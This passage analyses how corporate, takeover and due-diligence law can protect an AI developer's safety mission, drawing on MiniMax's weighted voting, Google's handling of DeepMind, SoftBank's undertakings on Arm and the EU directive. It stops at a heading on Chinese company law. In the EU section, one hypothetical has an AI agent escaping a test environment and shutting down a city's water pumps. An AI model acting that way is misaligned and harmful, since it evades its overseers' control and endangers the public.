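The difference in voting on changes to the articles matters most for a mission. Suppose Larkfield's founder keeps 30% of the shares at ten votes each, giving 81% of the votes. In London the founder alone could delete the safety clause, unless the articles required someone else's consent. In Hong Kong the founder would have only 30% of the votes on the deletion, and would need almost two thirds of the other shareholders' votes to reach 75%. The same rule makes it hard to add a safety clause after listing, so a founder who wants one should add it beforehand.

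Hong Kong also makes it difficult to give someone the power to protect the mission. HKEX defines a weighted voting right as any governance right out of proportion to its holder's economic interest, which appears to include a single share with a veto. Chapter 8A allows only extra votes, and only for directors. A trust can hold a founder's weighted shares, but according to *Share Capital*, part of MiniMax's draft prospectus, the trust must exist for estate or tax planning and leave the founder with some control. A trust set up to defend AI safety does not fit that description. A founder who promised to vote as a safety institute directs would also risk losing the extra votes, because they lapse if someone else gains control of them.

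London gives a founder more options. A charity could hold a guardian's share with a veto over changes to the company's purpose, and a foundation that invested before the listing could apparently hold weighted shares for ten years. The founder should arrange the veto while the company is still private and has few enough members for all of them to agree.

### MiniMax's votes

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. Its class A shares carry one vote each and its class B shares carry ten. Yan Junjie, the founder and chief executive, and Yun Yeyi, the president, hold all the class B shares.

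WireScreen reports that Yan had 72.1% of the votes at the listing. Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) describes a basic offer of about 25.4 million new shares, which is consistent with that figure. MiniMax then sold more shares under options attached to the offer, which reduced his share of the votes to 71.5%.

In July 2026 MiniMax sold another 35.6 million class A shares to investors. *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to its shareholders, lists the holdings after that sale.

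| Shares | Number | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's class A | 5,000,000 | 5.0 million |
| Yan's class B | 74,102,534 | 741.0 million |
| Yun's class B | 7,000,000 | 70.0 million |
| Other shareholders' class A | 263,132,774 | 263.1 million |
| Total | 349,235,308 | 1,079.2 million |

Yan therefore has 746 million of the 1,079.2 million votes, or 69.1%, with 22.65% of the shares. The simple formula would give him 74.5%, which is too high because some of his shares carry only one vote and Yun also has shares with ten votes each.

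With 69.1% of the votes, Yan can win any ordinary resolution on which his extra votes count. He can choose six of MiniMax's nine directors, and the other three are independent. The board decides which models to release, so he doesn't need a shareholder vote to release one.

He cannot carry the following decisions alone:

- changing the company's constitution
- changing the rights attached to a class of shares
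- appointing or removing an independent director
- appointing or removing the auditors
- voluntarily winding up the company

On these matters he has 22.65% of the votes. He also cannot vote on a deal between MiniMax and a related party if he has a material interest in it. When the board asked in August for fresh authority to issue shares before the next annual meeting, the listing rules barred him from voting in favour.

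The July sale reduced Yan's influence over the constitution more than the change in his overall votes suggests. Before the sale, he held 25.2% of the shares, enough to block any amendment alone, because Hong Kong normally requires a 75% majority to amend a listed company's constitution. He can now block one alone only if turnout is below about 90%, which is still likely at most meetings.

His control of ordinary decisions is much safer. If MiniMax issued all 69.8 million shares covered by the new authority, he would still have 64.9% of the votes. If he sold none of his own shares, he would lose his majority only after the company issued about 413 million more class A shares, more than doubling its present total.

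MiniMax describes its mission as "Intelligence with Everyone". Yan's votes let him decide what that means, including whether to publish a model's weights or charge for access. He and Yun have given a legally binding undertaking that any shareholder can enforce in the Hong Kong courts. It covers only the rules on weighted voting, such as the one that stops Yan from casting ten votes a share on a change to the company's constitution, so a shareholder could not use it to make him test a model.

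### Investors' objections and the replies

Investors object that weighted voting entrenches founders. Shareholders who own most of a company can normally replace managers who perform badly, but weighted voting may take that power away. A founder with a small stake also bears little of the cost of a mistake. If a founder with 5% of the shares wastes HK$1 billion, the other shareholders bear HK$950 million of the loss.

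Hong Kong's new limits allow a founder with 5% of the shares, at 20 votes each, to hold 51% of the votes. HKEX says this can happen only at a company worth at least HK$80 billion, because the 5% must be worth at least HK$4 billion, and that a stake this large ties the founder's interests to those of other shareholders. Opponents answered that a fixed sum does not replace a proportionate stake, particularly when share prices fall. The founder can also sell shares after the listing. HKEX rejected a requirement to keep a minimum stake, arguing that it would preserve the founder's control indefinitely.

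Supporters of the changes also pointed out that ordinary shareholders had never used their power to call a meeting at a Hong Kong company with weighted voting, and that the exchange had received no substantive complaints. This is weak evidence that shareholders are content, because calling a meeting can take up to 10% of the votes, counted at one vote a share, and the founder would win most resolutions anyway. Although 90% of respondents backed the 20-vote limit, only three of the 56 institutions that took part in the consultation were investment firms or asset managers, while 21 were law firms.

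The best argument for weighted voting is that a founder may understand a new technology better than the market does and need years to prove it. Research on American companies supports this argument for the early years after listing. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, found that companies with weighted voting started with higher valuations than similar companies without it, but on average lost this advantage within about six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent extra votes were worth less than those whose extra votes had an end date. Companies choose their own voting rules, so neither comparison proves that those rules caused the differences in value.

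The findings have led some investors to call for a time limit. Respondents in Hong Kong suggested ending the extra votes after five to ten years or letting shareholders vote on whether to keep them. HKEX refused, noting that Singapore, Britain and the United States impose no time limit on individual holders. A company can adopt a limit voluntarily, but its shareholders can later extend it. In July 2025 Wise's shareholders extended its weighted voting by ten years in the same vote that approved moving its main listing to the United States. Taavet Hinrikus, a Wise co-founder, had objected to combining the two questions.

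None of this research measures whether a company kept its mission. A founder who holds back a profitable but dangerous model may serve the mission while lowering the share price. Some investor safeguards could work against such a founder. Hong Kong, for example, requires a committee of independent directors to monitor whether the company is run "for the benefit of all its shareholders", and that committee could reasonably question a costly delay that protects only the public.

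### When the founder dies, leaves or changes his mind

In Hong Kong a founder's extra votes end when he dies or leaves the board. If Yan died, his class B shares would become class A shares and his estate would have 19.2% of MiniMax's votes, down from 69.1%. Yun would keep her ten votes a share, so her class B shares would carry 17% of the votes though they are only 2% of the company. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder, would have 9.6%. No one would have a majority, so a bidder could try to buy control, which was impossible without Yan's consent while he held his extra votes.

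The same would happen if Yan resigned from the board, even if he kept all his shares. Shareholders can hardly force him out, because he can use his extra votes when they vote on his removal. The exchange can end his extra votes by finding him unfit to be a director, for example after a fraud conviction. Releasing a dangerous model would not in itself be grounds for that finding.

Singapore's rules also end the extra votes when the holder dies or leaves, unless the other shareholders agree to let them continue. In London, a founder who leaves the board can keep the extra votes. This protects a cautious founder whom the other directors have pushed out, but also one who has lost interest. The articles should therefore state what happens to the votes when the founder retires or dies, and who then decides on the mission.

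No exchange ends a founder's extra votes because he has changed his mind about the mission. Yan could stop publishing weights or halve MiniMax's safety testing, and his votes would protect him from shareholders who disagreed. A precise clause in the articles could limit that freedom. In Hong Kong he could not delete such a clause alone, but in London a founder with three quarters of the votes could, unless a guardian had a veto.

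## Protecting a lab's mission when it is bought: UK subsidiary and takeover law

Extra votes keep other shareholders from overruling a founder, but the founder can still sell. A company that buys every share in a British AI developer becomes its only member. Most protections in a company's articles rely on members being able to disagree with each other, so they do little once there is only one member. DeepMind's founders sold to Google in 2014 with the promise of an ethics board, then spent years trying to negotiate back some of their independence.

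### One shareholder, three sections

Suppose a larger company buys all the shares in Larkfield, whose articles contain an entrenched rule that an outside body must test every model before release. Under section 21 of the *Companies Act 2006*, members amend the articles by special resolution, which the buyer can pass alone. The buyer can also skip the formal resolution, because courts accept the informal agreement of all the members instead. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 Extra questions*, a study aid for law students, identifies *Cane v Jones* as the important case on changing articles this way.

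Entrenching the mission in the company's articles does not protect it from a buyer who acquires all the shares, because section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets the members remove an entrenched provision if they all agree, and the buyer is then the only member. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a guide by the law firm Myerson, gives a requirement for an outsider's consent as an example of entrenchment, but on the section's wording the buyer could remove that too. An outsider who wants a lasting veto therefore needs to be a member, with at least one share.

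Myerson also notes that section 22(2), which limits when a company can add entrenched provisions, is not in force. Without it, founders with 75% of the votes can apparently entrench a clause shortly before a sale, even if a small investor objects. The guide is several years old, but in March 2025 the official text of the Act still listed section 22 as only partly in force.

The buyer can also replace the board under section 168, as Larkfield's founder could. The section requires special notice and a meeting but leaves other powers of removal intact, so the buyer can amend the articles to let itself dismiss directors by letter. A dismissed director keeps any right to compensation under the *Companies Act 2006*, but compensation does not put the director back on the board.

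### Directors with one person to please

A subsidiary's directors owe their duties to the subsidiary, not to its parent, and section 173 requires them to exercise independent judgment. They cannot simply hand over the company's money because the parent asks, especially if creditors might go unpaid. But section 172(1) requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and the parent is the only member. If the parent wants a model released early, the directors will struggle to explain how a delay benefits the parent.

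A purpose adopted under section 172(2) gives the subsidiary's directors better grounds to refuse the parent's instructions, until the parent deletes it. The standard articles for British companies also let shareholders, by special resolution, direct the board to take a particular action. Under section 251, a parent company does not owe a subsidiary the general duties of a shadow director merely because the subsidiary's board habitually follows its instructions.

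### DeepMind's promises, 2014 to 2021

Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, according to reports from the time cited in Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. The founders obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never published the board's membership, and later accounts describe only one meeting, in 2015.

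The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the founders had also secured a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It reportedly gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. If so, the contract had two weaknesses. The parties could argue indefinitely about whether a system was AGI, and DeepMind, an obvious party to enforce the agreement, now belonged to the company it would have to sue.

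In 2016 and 2017 the founders negotiated a term sheet, an outline of a deal, to make DeepMind more independent. Journalists later reported that Google proposed funding of $15 billion over ten years and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered about $1 billion. These figures come from interviews, not published contracts. A term sheet usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, and English courts do not enforce an agreement to keep negotiating. Hoffman's money could not secure independence either, because Google owned all the shares and nobody could force it to sell.

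The founders also proposed a legal structure that non-profits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board can advise Google, but it is a poor substitute for an outsider who can object.

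Google had a commercial reason to refuse. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, points out that Google had paid more than $500 million for the company and was still funding its losses. A non-profit DeepMind would have needed a funder for its researchers and computing, and that funder might have wanted control too. The founders' mistake was to leave the question open until after the sale, when Google could refuse.

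The military promise lasted longer. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025 in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. A founder who becomes a senior employee of the buyer may change his mind, or may find it awkward to hold his employer to an old promise, so he is a poor choice as the only person protecting it.

### Reorganising without touching the company

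In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes this as an attempt to keep up in the AI race. The change affected who managed the researchers, but it did not merge the British company with another company. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 state that it "had no impact on the operations of the company". So a clause requiring members to approve a merger of DeepMind Technologies Limited would probably not have applied.

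A bigger change came in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu has no separate chief executive title, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) says the change also moved Google's AI leadership from London to California.

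Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly "does not change", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some insiders feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. The move shows how easily an owner can move the people who carry out a mission without changing its wording, though the insiders' fear does not prove that testing got worse.

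By November, Kavukcuoglu was saying that being at the frontier was "priority zero", while also promising to keep humans in charge of AI systems that help build their successors (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google can rank those aims however it likes, because no outsider is known to have a right to object.

### What DeepMind Technologies Limited owns

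The DeepMind accounts for 2024 explain why rules inside the company would do little by themselves.

| Item | Figure in the 2024 accounts | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | One, held by DeepMind Holdings Limited | A single shareholder passes every resolution |
| Turnover | £1,325 million, from other Alphabet companies | The company has no outside customers to lose |
| Staff and related costs | £1,012 million, recharged by other Alphabet companies | The group can reassign the researchers |
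| Equipment and furniture | £176,000 | The computers that train the models belong elsewhere |
| Money owed by the group | £459 million | Much of the company's wealth is a claim on its owner's group |
| Financial support | A letter from Google LLC covering at least 12 months | The directors rely on it to treat the company as able to pay its debts |

DeepMind adds a margin to the fees it charges the Alphabet group, so its £174 million profit in 2024 reflects prices agreed within the group rather than success with the public. In 2023, it paid a dividend of £175 million on its one share.

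The accounts list two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind but was not on the company's board from the start of 2024 until the directors signed the accounts in July 2025. Google could therefore change his job in 2026 without using section 168. The "chairman" of a business unit is a different post from the chair of a company's board and carries no legal powers of its own.

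It is harder to tell who owns the models. In contract research, the customer usually owns the results. The only intangible asset on DeepMind's balance sheet is £1.2 million of goodwill, though accounting rules often keep a company's own inventions off its balance sheet. A safety clause in DeepMind's articles would therefore bind a business with no employees of its own, hardly any equipment and perhaps no models. The directors' statement about section 172 has the same limitation.

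### Binding the buyer

Founders can write their promises into the sale contract. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, a named third party, such as a safety institute, can enforce a term if the contract gives it that right. The contract should also require the institute's consent to any change to that term, because the buyer and sellers may otherwise reserve the power to change it without consent.

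Remedies are the weak point, because the institute loses no money if the buyer releases an untested model. Damages would be small, so the institute needs a court order. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open as its lease required, partly because judges are reluctant to supervise a business. Judges would be just as reluctant to enforce a vague promise of safety. A ban on releasing untested models is easier to enforce, because the court only has to forbid something. The ban should also bind the parent and its other subsidiaries, or the buyer can release the model through a sister company.

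A special share held by an outside trustee, like the guardian's share that Larkfield could have issued, keeps the buyer from becoming the sole shareholder. Reuters has used a similar arrangement since it listed in 1984, with independent trustees holding a single founders share that protects the news agency's independence. When Thomson, a Canadian publisher, bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees agreed to relax a limit on large shareholdings, and Thomson accepted the Reuters principles for the combined company. The share gave the trustees a place in the negotiations, but the protection depended on their judgment about when to give way.

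A buyer can move the work out of an AI laboratory more easily than out of a news agency. It could leave Larkfield's articles untouched, offer its researchers jobs at another subsidiary and train the next model there, leaving the trustee to protect a company with no work. To prevent this, the share must carry a veto over transfers of models, staff and major research contracts, and the buyer must promise not to get round it. Few buyers would accept such terms without paying less, since they often want the company so that they can move its people and technology around the group.

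Alternatively, the founders can keep the technology out of the sale by having a foundation own the model weights and patents and license them to Larkfield. The licence ends if Larkfield breaks the safety rules or changes hands without consent, so a buyer risks losing access to the company's main asset.

This works best for a stable technology. Model weights may be obsolete in a year, while the researchers who built them can build better ones for the buyer. The licence therefore has to cover improvements and later models trained with the foundation's technology, and lawyers could argue for years over what that includes. The foundation also needs income of its own, because it may hesitate to cancel a licence whose fees pay its staff.

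Founders can also keep a minority stake. With 26% of the votes they could block a change to the articles, but not the buyer's choice of directors. Keeping that stake can become expensive. If Larkfield is worth £1 billion and the buyer proposes raising another £500 million to pay for computing, the founders must find £130 million to keep their 26%. If they can't, and the buyer provides all the money, their stake falls to about 17% and they can no longer block amendments.

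Founders who kept a minority stake could go to court if the buyer treated them unfairly, but judges usually order the majority to buy the minority's shares. The founders would then leave with money, and no one would be left to defend the mission. Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Alphabet is an investor but not the sole owner. Axios reports that he hopes to make some decisions that do not purely serve financial interests. He has more room to refuse Alphabet's demands than DeepMind's founders had, though he still depends on Alphabet for cloud computing.

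### When the target is a listed company

The Takeover Panel, a British regulator, writes and enforces the Takeover Code, a set of rules for takeover bids. Since February 2025 the Code has mainly covered companies registered in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man whose shares trade on a market there, or did so in the previous two years. Some other companies that the older rules covered remain subject to it until February 2027. The Code does not cover a British AI developer that first lists in New York and has no London listing.

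The Takeover Code protects shareholders first. Once a bid is likely, the target's board cannot act to frustrate it without the shareholders' approval. The directors can warn that the bidder will close the safety team, but the shareholders decide whether to accept the offer. The bidder must publish its plans for the target's employees, headquarters and research.

A bidder's statement of intention must be honest and have reasonable grounds when it is made. If the bidder departs from it within 12 months, or another period the bidder has specified, the bidder must consult the Takeover Panel and publicly explain why. These rules discourage bluffing but leave the bidder free to respond to new circumstances.

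A post-offer undertaking is a binding commitment to do or not do something for a stated period. It must be precise enough for the Panel to judge compliance objectively. For example, a bidder could undertake to keep 200 safety researchers in London for five years, but not to "develop AI responsibly", because that depends on opinion. Only exceptions that the bidder set out in advance can excuse a breach. The Panel can require an independent supervisor to monitor the bidder and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking.

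Bidders choose whether to give undertakings, and usually do so only under pressure from politicians, shareholders or the target's board. The Panel introduced the system in January 2015, after Pfizer's attempt to buy the drug company AstraZeneca raised fears for British research. DeepMind had been sold a year earlier, and the Code would not have covered it anyway, because it was a private company whose shares had never traded publicly.

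### SoftBank's promises about Arm

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in September 2016. It gave undertakings that lasted five years:

- to at least double Arm's number of employees in the UK
- to keep technical staff at 70% or more of the UK workforce
- to increase the number of employees outside the UK
- to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge

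Arm had about 3,500 British employees by the end of the period, roughly twice as many as when it was sold, and its headquarters stayed in Cambridge. The undertakings were easy to check, and SoftBank had a strong reason to keep them. SoftBank might have expanded Arm without them, so the growth does not show how much they contributed. In March 2022, six months after the undertakings expired, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its worldwide workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States.

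The undertakings also did not require Arm to keep licensing its designs to competing chipmakers without favouring any of them, which was what many of its customers cared about most. In 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to one of those customers, Nvidia, for up to $40 billion. The undertakings did not prohibit the sale, and the companies abandoned it in 2022 after competition authorities objected. An AI developer could face the same problem if its buyer promised to protect jobs but made no commitment about who could use its models.

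The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of an AI company or attach conditions to it, but only to protect national security, not a founder's mission. China used a comparable power to reverse the sale of the start-up Manus.

### Before the founders sign

Founders have the most bargaining power before they sign, while the buyer still wants something from them. They should settle the following points in the sale documents, not in a term sheet for later:

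1. Find out which company will own the weights, employ the researchers and pay for the computing after the sale. The promises must bind that company and its parent.
2. Turn the mission into a few prohibitions that a stranger could check.
3. Choose an enforcer who will not work for the buyer. Give it a share with a veto, a right to enforce the contract, or both, and enough money to go to court.
4. Give the enforcer access to test results and notice of every planned release. It cannot stop a release that it learns about from the newspapers.
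5. Cover reorganisations as well as sales. The promises should survive if the buyer merges the laboratory with another team or moves its work to another country.
6. Make any later buyer of the company or its models accept the same terms before it completes the purchase.
7. Decide how long each promise lasts and who can relax it. A test that makes sense today may be useless in five years, so the enforcer needs the power to approve a better one.
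8. Ask what the buyer would pay without these terms. If the founders would give them up for another £50 million, they should tell their staff so before the sale, while people can still decide whether to stay.

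## Checking whether EU due-diligence law reaches AI risk

A buyer who owns every share in an AI developer can delete the safety clause from its articles of association, but the company's statutory duties remain. A European Union law requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment and act on what they find, regardless of their articles. It was written with factories and mines in mind, and it is much better suited to protecting the people who label training data than to addressing the risks of a dangerous model.

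### A duty to take reasonable steps

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) describes due diligence as identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm. It is a duty of conduct, so a company doesn't break the law merely because harm occurs. The current rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which member states must turn into national law.

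A company first broadly surveys its operations, its subsidiaries and its chain of activities (roughly, its suppliers and some of its distributors), using information it can reasonably obtain. It then studies the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It must try to prevent harm there, stop any that is already happening, and remedy any it caused or helped to cause. It must also run a complaints procedure and publish a yearly statement. It reviews the whole process at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change, which would probably include the release of a much more capable model.

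### From the 2022 proposal to the 2026 cut-back

The Commission originally wanted to change directors' duties too. According to ICAS's *European Commission adopts corporate sustainability due diligence Directive proposal*, directors would have had to set up and oversee due diligence, and to consider human rights when acting in the company's best interests. Member governments objected to EU interference in national rules on directors. In December 2022 their Council declined to include the duty of care, as Grieve reports in *European Council Declines to Mandate that Director Care Obligations Require Consideration*. The 2024 text also omits that duty. It requires the company to carry out due diligence and leaves directors' duties to national law.

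*Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of the Omnibus I package of amendments, then cut back the law.

| | 2022 proposal | 2024 directive | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 500 employees and €150 million turnover, with lower limits in some sectors | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
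| Directors' duty of care | Yes | No | No |
| EU-wide civil liability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ceiling on fines | Left to member states | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

The figures for 2022 come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission publishes proposal for a directive on corporate sustainability due diligence*, and the earlier ceiling on fines from Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*.

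The European Union justified the higher thresholds partly by arguing that the largest companies have the greatest impact on human rights and the environment. Company size is a poor measure of an AI developer's impact, because a few hundred people can build a model that affects millions.

Member states must pass the necessary laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. Their supervisory authorities will be able to investigate companies, order them to stop a breach and fine them. If severe and irreparable harm is imminent, they can also take interim measures.

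Anyone with objective grounds for concern can report a company to an authority, which must assess the report and give reasons for its conclusion. The retired engineer who could hardly sue Larkfield's board could report the company without owning a share. The authority could reject her concern, but if she had a legitimate interest in the matter, she could ask a court to review its decision.

Compensation is less certain. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) explains that each member state now decides whether companies are civilly liable for breaching the directive. Where national law makes a company liable, EU law still guarantees victims full compensation and at least five years to sue, and lets courts order the company to disclose evidence. A worker harmed by a developer's supplier may therefore have a claim in only some member states.

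### Which developers the thresholds catch

The due-diligence law covers an EU company if it exceeds both the employee and turnover thresholds, on its own or as the ultimate parent of a group. It covers non-EU companies, which now include British ones, if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many employees they have. In both cases, the company must meet these conditions in two consecutive financial years.

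| Developer | Relevant figures | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | More than 100,000 employees and about €34 billion turnover in 2024 | Yes |
| Mistral | A few hundred employees in 2025 | No |
| Aleph Alpha | About 200 employees and €41.5 million revenue | No |
| Alphabet | About $100 billion revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Invented American developer, €12 billion turnover, 12% of it in the EU | €1.44 billion in the EU | No |
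| The same developer with 13% in the EU | €1.56 billion in the EU | Yes |

The fine is based on worldwide turnover, so the American developer would risk up to €360 million once its European sales passed the threshold.

The employee test favours European AI developers, which can earn a great deal with a small staff. A French laboratory with 1,500 employees and €5 billion in turnover would be exempt, while an American rival of the same size would be covered if it earned a third of its turnover in the EU. Temporary agency workers count towards the 5,000-employee threshold, but a contractor's own employees generally do not. A laboratory could therefore rely on 10,000 data labellers employed by other companies and remain exempt.

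The directive covers only limited companies and similar businesses, along with regulated financial firms. An association such as LAION would fall outside it because of its legal form, regardless of its size.

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counted 2,907 companies above the new thresholds, belonging to 1,447 corporate groups, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus*. A third of the groups are headquartered outside the EU.

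### Four harms

If the American developer with 13% of its sales in the EU buys Larkfield, it must examine Larkfield's operations as well as its own. Whether a harm counts depends on where it arises and whether it involves one of the human rights or environmental rules the directive protects. The directive's annex lists most of these.

The European Union defines the chain of activities broadly for suppliers, including their work on producing goods or providing services and "the development of the product or the service". On the customer's side, the chain includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting for the company.

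**Data labelling.** Larkfield pays a contractor in Nairobi whose staff rate the model's answers and screen violent text. These workers help develop the product, so their work belongs to the chain. The annex protects fair wages, safe working conditions and a living income for the self-employed, so the contractor cannot avoid the rules by calling its staff freelancers. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, took home less than $2 an hour.

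Larkfield's parent would have to seek contractual promises from the contractor and check that it kept them. If Larkfield's prices or deadlines caused the low pay, the parent might have to change those. As a last resort, it would suspend the contract, unless that would clearly do more harm than the low pay, which it might if the workers had no other income.

**Data-centre supply.** Larkfield's suppliers include the cloud company that rents it computing and the businesses that make the chips and mine the metals in them. The directive covers forced labour in a mine, though the parent may struggle to trace a mine several contracts away. The annex also prohibits water use that denies people safe drinking water and emissions that damage their health. A data centre that dries up a village's wells would fall under this prohibition, but heavy electricity use alone probably would not. The 2026 amendment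 also removed the directive's requirement for a climate transition plan.

**Misuse by customers.** Suppose a customer uses Larkfield's model to attack a hospital and patients die. The annex protects the right to life, but the customer is not distributing, transporting or storing anything for Larkfield. The 2022 proposal would have reached further. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2024) shows that the proposal referred to the "value chain", which the Commission defined to include a product's use.

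A lawyer could still argue that the harm began in Larkfield's own operations, when it released the model despite its safety team's warning. The directive offers some support for this, because the measures it lists include changes to a company's "design and distribution practices". But the argument is too uncertain to rely on. A court would have to treat the release itself as an abuse of the right to life, and accepting the argument would bring customers' use of the model back into a law whose final definition excludes it.

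**Loss of control.** Suppose an AI agent breaks out of Larkfield's test environment and shuts down a city's water pumps. The harm involves no customer and begins in Larkfield's own operations, so the limits on the chain of activities don't matter. The annex includes a similar failure among its examples of abuses of the right to life, in which a security guard kills someone "due to a lack of instruction or control by the company".

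The difficulty lies in how companies choose what to examine. Suppose Larkfield puts the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people at one in 1,000 a year, or ten expected deaths a year, and already knows that 2,000 labellers earn too little to live on. The directive requires companies to consider both severity and likelihood but gives no formula for combining them, so Larkfield's parent could defend a decision to deal with the labellers first. The parent would also face no penalty under the directive if it took appropriate measures to assess the risk of an accident but honestly underestimated it.

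Due-diligence law suits labour conditions because an inspector can visit the workplace, ask people what they earn and compare the answer with a known standard. The buyer also has some power over the supplier. There is no comparable standard for how likely a model is to escape control, and compensation may be meaningless after a catastrophe.

### France's vigilance law

France has had a due-diligence law since 2017. It applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a vigilance plan that maps serious risks to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The law has no turnover threshold, but Mistral has far too few employees to be covered.

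France's duty of vigilance law has no regulator. Anyone with a legitimate interest can give a company formal notice and, if it has not complied after three months, ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can also claim damages. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal group La Poste to improve its vigilance plan, including its map of risks, and the appeal court upheld that decision in 2025.

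The most relevant case for AI concerns Idemia, a French biometrics company that supplied equipment for Kenya's digital identity system. Human rights groups sued it in Paris in 2022, arguing that its due-diligence plan neglected the risks its technology created for Kenyans. They objected to what a government might do with the product, and someone could similarly object to what users might do with an AI model. The parties settled after mediation, so the case did not establish how far the law covers a customer's conduct.

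France will have to align the core of its law with the EU's. The EU also allows member states to narrow their existing laws, particularly the range of companies they cover, but does not appear to require this.

### Reporting as a weaker route

The EU's sustainability reporting rules apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million of turnover. A successful AI developer could reach those thresholds years before it reached the due-diligence ones. Under the revised timetable in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CSRD and CSDDD Amendment Directive published in the Official Journal*, EU companies report in 2028 on the 2027 financial year. Parent companies from outside the EU follow a year later if they have more than €450 million of EU turnover and a large enough subsidiary or branch in the EU.

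The reporting rules require covered companies to explain their effects on people and the environment, but not to reduce them. A developer could report that its model endangered the public, release it anyway and still comply. It may also leave out trade secrets, which could include details of how a model works. The European Union has dropped its plan for reporting standards for each industry, so developers will not get a mandatory standard written for AI, though the Commission may still publish guidance for particular sectors.

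### Should due diligence cover AI risk?

The case for extending the directive is that it already has many of the necessary provisions. It covers a company's internal operations, so it could apply to a dangerous agent that the company never sells. Outsiders can complain, and the fines are large enough to matter to most companies. Lawmakers could add customers' use to the chain of activities and serious AI accidents to the annex. They could also lower the thresholds for AI developers. In its first review, due by 26 July 2031, the Commission must consider whether to return the thresholds to 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether to include companies in high-risk sectors.

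The counterargument is that product and AI regulation suits these risks better. A rule about models can apply to a laboratory of fifty people, and can require it to run a particular test before release and give the results to specialists. Due diligence largely lets the company decide which dangers deserve attention. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Extending due diligence to everything customers do would also burden sellers of ordinary software, who may know very little about how people use it.

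The reply is convincing for misuse and loss of control, because a public authority needs to know what a model can do before it causes harm, and a general duty to manage risk does not guarantee that knowledge. The reply is much weaker for data labellers, because testing a model does not show what they are paid, and the 2026 thresholds have left many of the companies that depend on their work outside the law's scope.

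EU law lets member states adopt due-diligence rules for specific products, services or situations without waiting for the 2031 review. "Emerging specific risks" are one accepted reason for such rules, but the rules cannot cover a whole sector. France could probably require any developer that buys data-labelling work to check how much the labellers earn. It would have less freedom to add safety rules for the models themselves, because the AI Act already covers them.

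## Reading a Chinese AI company: company law, Party organisations and state shares

European governments regulate AI developers from outside. In China, the Communist Party can also have an organisation inside the company, and public bodies often own part of it through several layers of funds. Who can change a developer's purpose depends on the company statute, the developer's own articles and some facts missing from the public register, so neither a Party organisation nor a state shareholding shows this by itself.

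### The Company Law by article

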